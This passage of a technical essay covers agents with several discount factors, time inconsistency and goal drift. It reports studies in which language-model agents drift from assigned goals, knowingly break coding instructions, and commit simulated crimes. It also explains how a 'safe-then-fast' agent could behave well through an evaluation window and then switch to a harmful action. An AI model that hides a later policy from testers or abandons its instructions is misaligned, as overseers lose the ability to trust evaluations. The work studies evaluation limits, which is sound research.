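Lattimore and Hutter proved that an equilibrium exists under mild conditions, but there can be several with different values. In their example of cashing in, the agent waits only if it expects to cash in at the next step. It can therefore plan to cash in at odd-numbered steps or at even-numbered ones. The first plan yields 1/2 and the second 2/3. They found surprisingly little research on how the players would settle on one equilibrium, and saw this as another reason to use time-consistent discounting.

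Equilibria can also be hard to compute. Gan and colleagues studied agents with a single reward whose discount factor changes from step to step. The game among later selves works the same way as it does for an agent with two goals at once. In one of their examples, the discount factor is 0.1 at the first step and 0.8 afterward. If it were always 0.1, the agent should stay where it is, and if it were always 0.8, the agent should move to a second state. In equilibrium, the agent instead moves to a third state, which gives a reward of 4 immediately and 3 at every later step, because it expects its more patient later self to accept a step without reward.

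Gan and colleagues proved that if the discount factors approach a limit at which no two essentially different policies tie for best, some equilibrium uses the same policy at every step from some point on. The policies for earlier steps can then be found by working backwards. But deciding whether any equilibrium starts with a given action is EXPTIME-hard, even if the discount factor changes only once, at some step T, so every general method takes exponentially long in the worst case. Working backwards is fast if T is small, but a 20-digit T is quick to write down and stands for an enormous number of steps. Gan and colleagues also give an algorithm for approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by deviating. It is fast if the discount factors converge quickly.

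### Pitis's impossibility theorem

An agent might hope to avoid the choice between committing and replanning by combining its goals in some other way than adding them up. Pitis proved that no method works if the agent's preferences ignore the past. The theorem rests on four axioms:

1. The agent's overall preferences, and its preferences under each goal, satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility. Rankings are never circular, and mixing two prospects with the same third one in the same proportion doesn't change which of them is better. There is also a continuity condition, under which no prospect is so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else.
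2. The agent is dynamically consistent, which means that today it ranks plans for tomorrow exactly as it will rank them tomorrow. This has to hold for each goal and for the overall preferences.
3. If two prospects are equally good under every goal, the agent is indifferent between them.
4. The method of combining goals works for any set of goals, including conflicting ones with different discount factors, and every goal can affect the result.

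By Harsanyi's theorem, the first and third axioms make the agent's overall value a weighted sum of its goals' values. The first and second axioms imply that a plan's value today is an immediate reward plus a discount factor times tomorrow's value. Pitis shows that these two requirements conflict.

In the work-and-play example, suppose the agent compares working with playing at step 1, with everything else unchanged. Working adds 0.3 under one goal and subtracts 0.5 under the other. At step 0, the agent discounts each amount at its own rate before adding them, which gives 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.02. At step 1, it adds them without discounting, which gives 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. Dynamic consistency requires the first result to equal the second times some positive discount factor, which is impossible because the results have opposite signs.

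The general proof uses two plans that are equally good under one goal but not under the other. The agent's preference between them depends only on the second goal, so its overall discount factor must equal that goal's factor. Reversing the roles of the goals shows that it must also equal the first goal's factor. Both goals would therefore need the same discount factor, but the fourth axiom allows them to differ.

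The replanning agent violates the second axiom, and an agent that always works because it cares only about the patient goal violates the fourth. Pitis keeps all four axioms but drops the underlying assumption that the agent's preferences are independent of its history.

His solution is to multiply each goal's weight by that goal's discount factor after every step. In the work-and-play example, the weights at step 1 become 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work, so the agent works even if it plans again from scratch with these weights. An agent that replans with updated weights therefore acts the same way as one that keeps to its first plan.

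The agent needs to store only one number per goal, whereas the number of possible histories can grow exponentially with their length. A clock can replace these numbers if the discount factors are constant, but Pitis also allows discount factors that depend on the state and the action. Two agents that have been running for the same time can then have different weights, so a clock is not enough.

The theorem determines only the ratios between the weights. Scaling all the weights together changes the agent's overall discount factor but not its choices. Pitis considers the choice of this factor a normative question and leaves it open.

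### Does the first step decide everything?

Pitis also raises an objection to his own solution. A dynamically consistent agent's preferences at the first step determine what it does at every later step. Pitis compares this to a generation that has to carry out the wishes of its ancestors, and he considers it a strong argument against using dynamic consistency to set long-term policy.

Pitis points out that with infinitely many steps and bounded values, some finite number of early steps would determine the outcome even if the preferences of all steps were added up with positive weights to give each step some influence. An agent could instead treat all steps alike and follow the best stationary policy, which is to work all the time. It would then miss the chance to play at step 0, which would benefit it at that step without making any later step worse.

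Pitis therefore proposes two compromises. In the first, the agent commits for N steps at a time and then resets its weights. With N = 10, it plays at steps 0, 10, 20 and so on, repeating this cycle indefinitely, and scores about 3.04 measured from the start. Judged by its preferences at the first step, the agent loses little, because those preferences give the distant future little weight. Playing once and then working for 30 steps already scores 3.09 whatever the agent does afterwards, which is more than it would score by working for ever.

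The second compromise, which Pitis calls historical discounting, lets the influence of past preferences fade gradually. After each step, the agent updates each goal's weight as follows:

new weight = η × (old weight × goal's discount factor / overall discount factor) + (1 − η) × original weight

The number η ranges from 0, where the agent replans with its original weights, to 1, where it is committed. In the work-and-play example with an overall discount factor of 0.9, if η is above 0.9, the agent plays exactly once and then works. If η is between 0.6 and 0.9, it plays for longer before working, and if η is 0.6 or below, it plays forever. An agent can therefore change its behaviour without being fully committed, as long as its earlier weights keep enough influence.

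If preferences change, "original weight" in the formula means the weight the agent would choose now if it were starting afresh. Pitis gives an example in which the agent gradually comes to value occasional play. Over the first ten steps, weight moves from the original play goal to a new one, which has a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards play only if the agent hasn't played recently. The last column of the table shows each plan's value under the agent's preferences at the first step.

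| η | What the agent does | Value at the first step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 0.3 | Plays for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Plays for 3 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 0.95 | Plays once, works for 23 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.163 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.198 |
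| 1 | Plays once, then works for ever | 3.200 |

With η = 0.98, the plan's value at the first step is only 0.002 less than that of full commitment. But the agent doesn't act on its new preferences until step 51, even though they have finished changing by step 10.

### Groups whose members differ in patience

Economists have studied the same problem in groups. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, describe a household whose members, Constantine and Patience, have discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8 and always share the same benefits. If they add up their values, 10 units today count as 20 and 15 units tomorrow count as 19.5, so they take the 10. If both options come a day later, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they prefer to wait for the 15. Together they have a bias towards the present that neither has alone.

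Jackson and Yariv proved that this problem arises even when a group doesn't add up its members' values. If the members have different discount factors and the group follows any option that all of them prefer, its choices are time inconsistent unless one member dictates them. They also proved, in this paper and in the published version, *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), that voting without a dictator leads to circular rankings. They suggest that the theorem may also apply within one person, if the brain combines motives that differ in patience. In their laboratory experiments, participants chose for groups whose members had different discount factors. Three quarters of the participants showed a bias towards the present, and fewer than 2 per cent were time consistent by Jackson and Yariv's definition.

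Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, object to that definition, which combines stationarity with time invariance. A group can be time consistent without a dictator if it gives up time invariance. They proved that a planner who maximises a weighted sum of the members' values is time consistent exactly when the planner multiplies each member's weight by that member's discount factor at every step. The planner may also rescale all the weights together. Pitis later derived the same rule for an agent with several goals. Planners who keep the weights constant are time invariant, but if the members' discount factors differ, no planner who gives weight to every member can be both time invariant and time consistent.

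The disagreement affects how to interpret the experiments. Laboratory participants chose once between fixed streams of payments, which tests whether their preferences are stationary. Millner and Heal argue that testing time consistency would require giving the group its first payment and then asking the participant to choose again between what remains. They also cite a 2014 study of household spending by Adams and others, which rejected the combination of time consistency and time invariance but found considerable support for time-consistent preferences with shifting weights. If that reading is right, some households behave more like committed agents than like replanning ones.

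### Whether a rational agent should commit

The case for commitment is strong if the alternative is to replan forever. In the work-and-play example, the committed plan is worth 3.20 judged from step 0, and 3.00 judged afresh from any later step with equal weights. Replanning forever is worth 1.00 from every step. So the agent is better off with the committed plan at every step, even those where it would like to deviate.

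But at step 1 the agent could do even better by playing once more and working from step 2 on, which would be worth 3.20 as valued at step 1. Strotz argues that it isn't rational to follow a plan that was best at an earlier date if it isn't best now. In his view, a person whose preferences shift this way isn't irrational, but a rational person has to take the shift into account.

A defender of commitment can reply that the better plan isn't available, because an agent that makes an exception at step 1 will have the same reason to make one at step 2. This reply shows that the agent needs some way to stop making exceptions, but it doesn't show that step 0 should be the only exception. An agent that works from the start also does better than the replanning agent at every step, and it gives no step special treatment.

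If the agent can change its later incentives, it does not have to rely on its own resolve. Strotz mentions penalties that people set for their future selves. In the work-and-play example, a penalty of slightly more than 0.20 for each step of play after step 0 would make play worth less than 0.30 at each of those steps. Even a replanning agent would then work from step 1 on, and it would never incur the penalty.

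When the goals belong to different people, commitment raises a separate question of fairness. Millner and Heal imagine twins, impatient Ada and patient Bertha, who inherit a fortune on their 60th birthday. A planner gives each of them half and returns ten years later, when Ada has spent far more of her share than Bertha. A time-invariant planner would ignore the past and divide what is left equally, giving some of Bertha's savings to Ada. Millner and Heal expect most people to find this unfair and to side with a time-consistent planner, who would leave the money where it is.

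They also show that a time-consistent planner can keep each twin's weight constant instead of caring less and less about Ada. The choices are the same if each twin's welfare includes everything she has enjoyed since the inheritance, discounted back to that date. On this view, the first day's preferences don't override later ones, because the planner judges whole lives at every date. The same is true of the committed agent in the work-and-play example, which at step 1 has already had its 0.5 from play.

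This defence depends on having a natural starting date, such as the day of the inheritance. If an agent replans for 100 steps and then commits to a plan, it plays once more at step 100 and works from then on, so its behaviour depends on when it commits.

The argument is also weaker when different people are affected at different times. In Millner and Heal's second example, a country discovers enough oil to last for generations, and the citizens alive in each period decide how much to extract. Some of them care more about future generations than others. Each generation weighs the opinions of its own members, and the impatience of earlier generations is no reason to give its own impatient members less weight. Millner and Heal therefore consider time invariance the more realistic assumption here, but they don't claim it is the right way to decide.

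## Whether trained AI agents meet the conditions

Developers build an AI agent by training a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers that turns inputs into actions, until it does well on some collection of tasks. They do not write down the agent's goals and discount factors and solve for the best plan. Whether the agent has several discount factors, can tell the time or keeps to a plan is therefore an empirical question, and the answer varies from system to system.

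### Agents trained with more than one discount factor

Reinforcement learning is the kind of training closest to the theory. The agent acts and collects rewards, and the training algorithm makes actions that led to more reward more likely. Most such systems use one discount factor, but a few older ones used more than one.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, trained agents on Atari games with two rewards, the game score and a bonus for reaching situations unlike those the agent had met before. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards can lie hundreds of steps apart, the method averaged 8,152 points, against 2,497 without the bonus and 4,753 for an average human player. Burda and colleagues used discount factors of 0.999 for the score and 0.99 for the bonus, which they chose by trial. Raising the score's factor from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved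 the results, but raising the bonus's factor as well made them worse.

Formally, this is a weighted discounted criterion with a patient goal, the score, and an impatient one, the bonus. Seen from the start of a game, the relative weight of the score doubles about every 77 steps, and after a thousand steps it is about 8,500 times its initial value. But training doesn't produce this shift. For each situation, the network estimates the future score and the future bonus, both discounted from the current step, and the algorithm adds the two estimates in the same way at step 1,000 as at step 0. An agent that learned about work and play by this method would play at every step, as the replanning agent does.

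*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent whose network estimates the value of each action under many discount factors at once. The agent takes the action with the highest weighted sum of these estimates, which approximates hyperbolic discounting, and it applies the same weights at every step. It beat a strong standard agent in 14 of 19 Atari games. Another version learned the same estimates but acted on only one discount factor, and its performance was not significantly different. So the extra discount factors seem to have helped the network learn, while acting on several time scales made little difference.

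Costs can also have their own discount factor. OmniSafe, a software package for training agents under cost limits, has separate settings for the reward and cost discount factors, and each accepts any value from 0 to 1. A developer could recreate the earlier fast-and-safe example by entering 0.99 and 0.9, but an agent without a clock couldn't follow the best plan for that example.

### Why a network without a clock can't switch

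A network with fixed weights produces the same action probabilities whenever it receives the same input. If the input describes only the current state, the network can represent only stationary policies, regardless of the rewards or the length of training. Adding the step number to the input removes this limit. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2018 study by Pardo and others in which this change improved the results of existing algorithms on tasks with a time limit. Some of Burda and colleagues' agents had recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next and so could in principle count the steps themselves.

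However, a clock alone is not enough for the work-and-play agent to learn the switch. If it has a step counter but its training still adds the two goals with fixed weights at every step, it learns to play forever. To learn the switch, it needs training that discounts each reward back to the first step. Scoring whole runs from the start would do this.

Training is different again for language models, the systems behind chatbots and most current AI agents. verl's *Config Explanation*, the guide to a package for reinforcement learning on language models, lists a single discount factor and sets it to 1.0 in its example, so a reward counts the same however late in a response it arrives. Developers can make the reward include a penalty when the model strays from a reference model, but the same discount factor applies to that penalty. Goals that share a discount factor add up to one goal, so under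 these settings only the approaching end of the response gives the model a reason to change its behavior partway through. The package also accepts custom reward functions, so a developer could still create a second time scale by making one part of the reward shrink as the step number rises.

None of this determines which goals a language model ends up with. The model also learns from human writing, in which people often weigh the present against the future, and it may have picked up some of their patience or impatience. Several research groups have tried to measure this.

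### Asking language models about money and delay

In the usual test, a model chooses between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later. *Utility Engineering* (2025) offered models $1,000 now or various sums after 1 to 60 months, and found the later sum that each model valued equally at each delay. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the resulting curve was close to a hyperbola. A hyperbola is a blend of many constant discount factors, so this result could support the first premise, though the main analysis left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve.

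In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave language models a standard 27-question test designed for people. It yields a number k, where a reward D days away counts 1/(1 + kD) as much as one today. People in the comparison group had a k of about 0.013, so a reward lost half its value in 77 days. The models had values below 0.005, so the same loss took more than 200 days. The models seem much more patient than people, but the result was fragile. Asking them to reason step by step made a small model less patient and a larger one more patient.

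*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied the delay before a later payment and the premium for waiting. A model with any sensible discount rate should choose the later payment more often as the premium grows and less often as the delay grows. Most models, including several that reason before they answer, did not follow this pattern.

Such tests also may not measure the model's own patience. In *EconEvals* (2025), the model chooses on behalf of a user between 100 dollars now and a larger sum after a month, six months, a year or five years. Its choices imply an interest rate, but this may be a guess about what the user would want. In a further test, the prompt names an interest rate and the model has to choose accordingly. Passing this test shows that the model can apply a rate it is given, but is little evidence about any rate of its own.

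*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) quotes one model's explanation of its choices between 20 cents in four weeks and an earlier payment that fell from 20 cents to 13. The model wrote that it had no personal preferences or "inherent sense of time", and that it had estimated a switching point from research on human impatience. Models' accounts of their own reasoning are often unreliable, so this doesn't prove that the model was imitating human answers, but imitation would produce the same hyperbola as real impatience.

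A better sign of what guides a model's choices is whether it uses time correctly when the answer matters. In 960 prompts, Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered models either 20,000 dollars in six months or a much larger sum in ten years. Where the prompt set a deadline of one to five years, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Their main subject, the small model Qwen3-4B, chose the larger sum in 47 to 53 per cent of cases, depending largely on the order of the options. Of 30 models, only leading commercial ones reached 95 to 100 per cent accuracy, and some of those used a crude rule that failed at longer horizons.

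The same researchers changed Qwen3-4B's preference by adding a fixed pattern to the activity of one of its layers, which raised the odds of a long-term answer relative to a short-term one about 3.4-fold. So something in the network influences such choices. They tested only single questions and left conversations and agents that act over many steps to later work.

All these tests are also limited because they measure only how models discount money. The first premise requires two goals with different discount rates, so a test would have to measure, for example, how a model discounts a user's convenience and, separately, how it discounts the user's safety. A single discount curve for money, hyperbolic or not, doesn't show that an agent has two such goals. An agent's choices in a questionnaire also may not carry over to its actions.

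### Clocks and step zero

Knowing how much time has passed is the easiest condition to meet. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes language-model agents that ran for 15 days in a simulated town whose clock follows New York time. The agents had a calendar, a diary and a memory that recorded when each event happened. An agent without these aids can often estimate how long it has been working from the length of its context, the text the model receives when it acts. It can no longer do so if the software drops or shortens old messages and keeps no dates.

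The clock can be quite inaccurate and still be useful. The earlier agent with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99 and a weight of 0.1 on the patient goal should switch at step 25, but switching at step 20 or 30 lowers its score by only about half a per cent. An agent would therefore get most of the benefit from knowing roughly whether a job has just begun or has been going on for a while.

It is harder to decide what counts as step 0. In the theorems, it is when the agent forms its plan. For a deployed language model, it could be the start of a conversation, the start of a task or the day the developer released the model. The prediction depends on this choice. Suppose the agent that switches at step 25 has conversations of 20 steps each. If it counts from the start of each conversation, it never switches. If it counts from its release and has one conversation after another, it switches during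 the second conversation and never goes back. With conversations of 100 steps, an agent that restarts its count would serve the impatient goal for the first quarter of each one. An observer who averaged its behavior by calendar date would then see no trend.

Training doesn't settle when an agent would start counting time either. In a setup such as verl's, each training episode begins with a prompt and ends with a response, so the rewards never depend on how long the model has been in use. If a model learned to count its steps, it would most naturally start from the prompt. Running thousands of copies at once adds another complication, because each copy has its own first step even if they all see the same date.

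One agent can even have different boundaries for different goals. Burda and colleagues ended the total for game score when each game ended, but let the total for novelty continue into the next game. They reasoned that a curious player who dies while looking for a secret room can still explore afterwards.

### Commitment and the gain from switching

A language model chooses each action from its current context, so nothing forces it to follow an earlier plan. But if its instructions or its own notes include a plan to change behavior later, that plan is in its context at every step and can take the place of commitment. For instance, the agents in Emergence World could keep to-do lists and set up routines.

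Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents carry out a written plan of this kind. Each agent managed a fictional firm's investments, and each step was one quarter. Its lasting goal was to reduce the emissions of the companies it invested in, but its instructions were to pursue profit first, until the firm reached a target such as $5 billion in assets. The agent had to notice when the firm reached the target, then buy low-emission stocks and sell its other stocks.

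The results varied widely among the four models, all from 2024. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet still made the switch after 64 steps of profit-seeking, which filled more than 90,000 tokens. In 240 runs, the share of its budget spent on low-emission stocks never fell below its usual level. GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, often failed after only 16 steps. All the models were worse at selling old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

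Some agents can therefore follow a plan that changes course late. However, the experimenters wrote this plan, and the switch was triggered by an event, not the date. A stationary policy can make the same switch if the state includes the firm's assets.

An agent would develop its own plan with a switch in it only if training rewarded the switch noticeably. The gain can be tiny, such as the 0.4 per cent in the earlier example, and could easily be lost in the noise of training. When Burda and colleagues repeated their best setting with ten random starting points instead of five, they got very different results. They suspected that single choices, such as going left or right out of the first room, largely determined the outcome.

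### Goal drift in long runs

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to depart from its assigned goal over time. In another part of their study, Arike and colleagues gave the investment agents one goal for 30 steps and sent them emails and news articles that argued for the opposite goal. They measured drift as how much less of the budget went to stocks serving the assigned goal than in undisturbed runs, averaged over 20 runs. A score of 0 means no drift, and 1 is the maximum.

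With a brief statement of the goal, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the assigned goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling the agents that this was their only goal removed most of the drift. That is hard to reconcile with the agents having planned from the start to switch for reasons of their own, although a strong instruction might also change how much weight they give each goal.

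In the experiments with a written plan, "drift" means almost the reverse: a high score means that the agent kept seeking profit when it should have changed. Arike and colleagues suspected that agents copy the pattern of their own earlier actions, and they tested this by altering the record of the profit phase. When they replaced the record with one message of equal length that repeated a single token, most drift scores fell sharply. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with meaningless sentences, drift rose with the number of such replies. Most of the correlations behind this comparison were not statistically significant, so they call the evidence suggestive. If they are right, a long record makes agents less likely to change course, and an agent that planned a late switch would have to overcome its tendency to repeat earlier actions.

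Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, mostly from 2025. Over 30 steps of pressure, all except the older GPT-4o mini showed almost no drift from the goal of profit. The researchers then had each model take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, and watched the next 10 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash now drifted too. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the assigned goal.

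These models had the same instructions in both cases and were still pursuing their goal at step 30 of their own runs, so the step number can't explain the difference. Either the text of the record or the portfolio that came with it must have caused it, and the experiment doesn't fully separate the two. After a similar takeover in the version with a written plan, many models spent new money correctly but failed to sell the stocks they had inherited.

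In a simulated emergency room, the agents had to put insured patients first despite pressure to go by medical need. Most models recovered after a takeover, and Menon and colleagues think this may be because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio.

In another test, each model sought profit for 15 steps, then continued under instructions rewritten to ask for low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models changed their behavior at once, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit.

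The behavior closest to a planned switch appears in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026), which tested three coding agents on 12 tasks in random order, with ten runs for each condition. In one condition, the agent had instructions to put speed first and skip a security check, but the code contained comments with arguments for the check. GPT-5 mini obeyed at first, but by step 9 it was breaking the instruction in every run. A second language model reviewed the runs and judged all these violations deliberate.

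This looks like a short-term goal, speed, giving way to a long-term one, security. The tasks came in random order, so the change can't be explained by later tasks being harder. But the comparison runs without comments are evidence against a planned switch. In a similar test about privacy, GPT-5 mini never broke the instruction when there were no comments and almost always did when there were. A switch that depended on the step number should appear in both cases, because both have the same number of steps.

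In one exception, GPT-5 mini and another model, Grok Code Fast 1, were told to write passwords directly into the code for convenience, and they complied less and less often even without pressure. The reviewing model found no deliberate violations in this case, so Saebo and colleagues suspect that the agents were simply failing to follow the instruction.

### Fifteen days in Emergence World

The town in Emergence World can be observed for much longer. Akkil and colleagues ran five copies of it, each with ten agents and the same rules and starting conditions. Four copies each used a single model for all the agents (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth used a mixture. One of the main measures was the running total of punches, thefts and acts of arson, all of which the rules forbade.

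The agents in the Claude town committed no such crimes, and all survived. In the Grok town, violence spread quickly, and all ten agents were dead within four days. Crimes in the Gemini town accumulated throughout. The GPT-5-mini agents committed few crimes but didn't cooperate, and none survived. In the mixed town, crime rose quickly and then levelled off, and three agents were left at the end.

Akkil and colleagues report what they call normative drift. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6 per cent of their actions among themselves but in only 0.4 per cent in the mixed town, while the rate for Claude agents rose from zero to 0.04 per cent. These figures compare the same model among different agents, not an agent's early behaviour with its late behaviour, so they aren't evidence of change over time in the sense used here.

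The running totals show how crime changed over time, but they are easy to misread. In the Gemini town, the most lawless of the towns that lasted, the total rose almost in a straight line, so the crime rate was roughly constant. By this measure, behaviour changed least there. In the mixed town the total flattened because the rate fell. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the behaviour had run its course or that the agents had begun to restrain one another. Deaths could also explain the fall, particularly since two agents committed 91 per cent of the crimes.

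The published figures come from one representative run per town, though repeated runs followed the same general course. The agents also read live news and weather, so outside events may have affected their behavior. The study shows that groups of agents can develop very differently over two weeks, but it doesn't isolate elapsed time as a cause.

### Other reasons for behaviour to change

An agent may behave differently late in deployment for many reasons besides having goals with different discount factors, and several of these can produce the same shift towards patience.

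Learning is the easiest of these to mistake for goals on several time scales. Fedus and colleagues describe an agent that doesn't discount at all but may die at any step, at a constant rate it doesn't know. If its beliefs about that rate follow an exponential distribution with a mean of about 5 per cent per step, its chance of surviving t steps is 1/(1 + 0.05t). The agent therefore discounts future rewards hyperbolically, although it has a single goal. In their example, the agent chooses among paths, where path i pays i and takes i² steps. At the start, paths 4 and 5 are equally good and better than the rest.

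Suppose, going beyond their example, that the agent has to wait before it chooses. If it is still alive after 20 steps, it has reason to lower its estimate of the risk to about 2.5 per cent, and should take path 6. After 100 steps, it should take path 11. An observer would see the agent grow steadily more patient in the same state, simply because it has survived.

Exploration can fade in a similar way. In Burda and colleagues' system, the novelty bonus shrinks during training as the network learns more of the game, so the game score gains influence even if both discount factors are equal. An agent whose network no longer changes in deployment does not show this trend unless it keeps a memory of what it has already seen.

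Circumstances can change without an observer easily noticing. Once the agents in Montezuma's Revenge had collected all the points they reliably knew how to get, they often spent their time jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser beams. They would presumably have switched to these apparently pointless risks whenever those points ran out, whether that happened early or late.

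A known end date also changes behaviour, as with the agent that cashes in at the last step. The timing of this change depends on how many steps remain, so postponing the end should postpone the change. In a task without an end, the timing of a switch planned because of different discount factors depends on how many steps have passed.

### How to tell a planned switch from drift

An experimenter could test whether an agent's behavior changes because of a planned switch or because text has accumulated in its context. One test would change only the date or step number and keep the rest of the context the same. The timing of a planned switch should depend on the date or step number shown. Another test would erase the accumulated text but keep the date or step number. Drift caused by that text should then disappear, while a planned switch should remain. If the experimenter also controls the weights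 of the agent's goals, the theory predicts how much earlier or later the switch should occur when those weights change.

It would be even more informative to let the agent make a binding choice at the start about what it will do at some later step. In other runs the agent would choose freely when that step arrives. The two choices together distinguish the main possibilities:

| Binding choice at the start, for a later step | Free choice at that step | Most likely explanation |
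|---|---|---|
| New behaviour | New behaviour | Planned change |
| New behaviour | Old behaviour | Replanning |
| Old behaviour | New behaviour | Drift, or something the agent did not foresee |
| Old behaviour | Old behaviour | No change over time |

In the work-and-play example, both the committed and the replanning agent would choose at step 0 to work at step 1, but only the committed agent would still choose work if left free to decide at step 1. Because the step-0 choice is binding, an agent could hide its plan only by giving it up. An agent that foresees a deadline would also fall in the first row, so the experimenter would have to vary the end date separately.

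None of the experiments on AI agents described here has made this comparison. In the questionnaires about money, models choose in advance but aren't asked again when the later date arrives. The drift experiments record what agents do late in a run, but the agents aren't asked beforehand to commit to what they will do. Halevy asked his students to choose in advance and then again four weeks later, an experiment that might take an afternoon with an AI agent.

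## What tests at the start of a deployment can show

Testers who approve an agent after watching it for T steps usually assume that it will keep behaving well because it behaved well during those steps. This reasoning is sound for an agent with a stationary policy, as long as the testers have seen the states that matter often enough. If the policy depends on the step number, the reasoning can fail no matter how much data they collect.

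### Fifteen identical steps

Two agents choose at every step between the fast and the safe action from the earlier budget example. One has a cost budget of zero, so it never chooses the fast action. The other has a budget of 2 and follows the safe-then-fast plan. It chooses the safe action at steps 0 to 14, may choose the fast action at step 15, and always chooses the fast action from step 16 on.

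If the evaluation covers only the first 15 steps, both agents produce the same record of 15 safe actions, so no statistic computed from that record can distinguish them. A tester who initially thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the agent was safe-then-fast should still think so at the end.

Running more copies doesn't help testers detect the safe-then-fast agent. A thousand copies of it would produce 15,000 safe actions, which is strong evidence only against an agent that goes fast at random. If a stationary agent went fast in more than one step in 5,000, the testers would have had at least a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. Running a single copy of the safe-then-fast agent for two more steps would expose it, if the testers knew to wait. With a budget of 0.01 instead of 2, they would have to wait until about step 66.

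The argument applies only to the agents' behavior. Someone who could read the budget or the plan from an agent's code could tell the two agents apart before the first step.

### An agent that looks worst at the start

An agent can also fail early tests and later become safe. With the discount factors swapped and a budget of 10, the best plan is to go fast at steps 0 to 9 and play safe from step 11 on. During the first ten steps, this agent behaves exactly like one that always goes fast.

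Suppose the testers compare this agent with a stationary agent that has the same budget and goes fast a tenth of the time. In the first ten steps, the first agent goes fast ten times and the stationary one about once. Over the first 1,000 steps, the first agent goes fast ten or eleven times and the stationary one about 100 times. Testers who wanted few fast actions in the long run would choose the wrong agent if they relied on the first ten steps.

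Both errors arise because early tests take place when the agent's impatient goal has the most influence. These tests understate the risk if the patient goal favours the harmful action, and overstate it if the impatient goal does.

### How long the window has to be

To see an agent's final policy, testers have to watch beyond its switching time. They don't know its goals, but they may be willing to assume limits on them. Suppose the patient goal's discount factor is at least r times the impatient goal's. Suppose also that the most the impatient goal could ever gain, with its weight included, is at most K times the smallest mistake for the patient goal. Leaving ties aside, the earlier bound on the switching time then guarantees that an optimal agent has settled by the first step n that satisfies

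n > ln K / ln r

| Discount factors | K = 100 | K = 10,000 | K = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.9 | 49 | 97 | 145 |
| 0.99 and 0.98 | 454 | 908 | 1,361 |
| 0.99 and 0.989 | 4,557 | 9,114 | 13,671 |

A cautious guess about K lengthens the window only slightly, since multiplying K by 100 adds just 48 steps in the first row. A small gap between the factors lengthens it much more. The relative weight of the patient goal grows by about 10 per cent a step in the first row and by about 0.1 per cent in the last, so the window has to be almost a hundred times longer. At one step a day, 4,557 steps take twelve and a half years. Testers can't name a sufficient window at all if they can't rule out an even smaller gap, or if two actions might serve the patient goal almost equally well, because K then has no upper limit.

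The bound also applies only to agents that optimise perfectly. At the start, a reward at step 4,557 has practically no value, so a slightly imperfect agent could do almost anything by then, although its behaviour would still matter to people.

For agents with a cost budget, the size of the gap between the discount factors for costs and earnings may not affect when they switch. If the safe-then-fast agent discounted earnings by 0.9001 instead of 0.99, it would still switch at the same step, because waiting is worthwhile whenever earnings are discounted more slowly than costs. The timing depends on the budget and the discount factor for costs. With the same budget of 2 but factors of 0.99 for costs and 0.999 for earnings, the agent would play safe for 389 steps.

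Watching past the switching time is still not enough if the important state doesn't come up. A good bicycle has about an 11 per cent chance of lasting ten more weeks without becoming worn, and testers who watched the courier during such a stretch would learn nothing about when worn bicycles go for service. Carmon and Bäuerle and colleagues point out that models with infinitely many states may have no switching time.

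### What behaviour leaves open

Testers might hope to learn an agent's goals and discount factors from its early behaviour and then calculate what it will do later. Inverse reinforcement learning methods are meant to infer an agent's rewards from its actions. Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* examines what these methods can't recover even with unlimited data.

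Skalse and Abate assumed a well-informed observer, who knows how the environment works, how the agent discounts, and the probability of every action in every situation. The agent chooses better actions more often but doesn't always choose the best one, so these probabilities also show how much better one action is than another. They considered committed agents, replanning agents and agents that plan around their later selves, all in tasks that end after a limited number of steps.

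Even so, several rewards fit the same behaviour. The researchers proved that for any reward, some other reward produces identical behaviour under the agent's discount function but different behaviour under another. This holds in every such task where the agent's actions affect the chance of reaching some state, provided the two discount functions differ at a one-step delay.

The hotel manager example shows why this matters for tests. Suppose the manager can accept an offer every year, and an observer doesn't know which of two versions it is. The first gives each owner 1 at once and has no later effects. The second gives each owner 5 at once but costs each of them 8 a year later. At the start, the manager values a payment one year away at half its immediate value, so the second version is worth 5 − 4 = 1 per owner, the same as the first.

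A committed manager becomes more patient over time. Between year 3 and year 4, a payment loses only 37 per cent of its value, so the second version is worth 5 − 8 × 0.63 ≈ −0.04. The manager would therefore accept the second version in years 0, 1 and 2 and refuse it from year 3 on, but would accept the first version every year. Acceptances in the first three years therefore don't show whether the manager will keep accepting.

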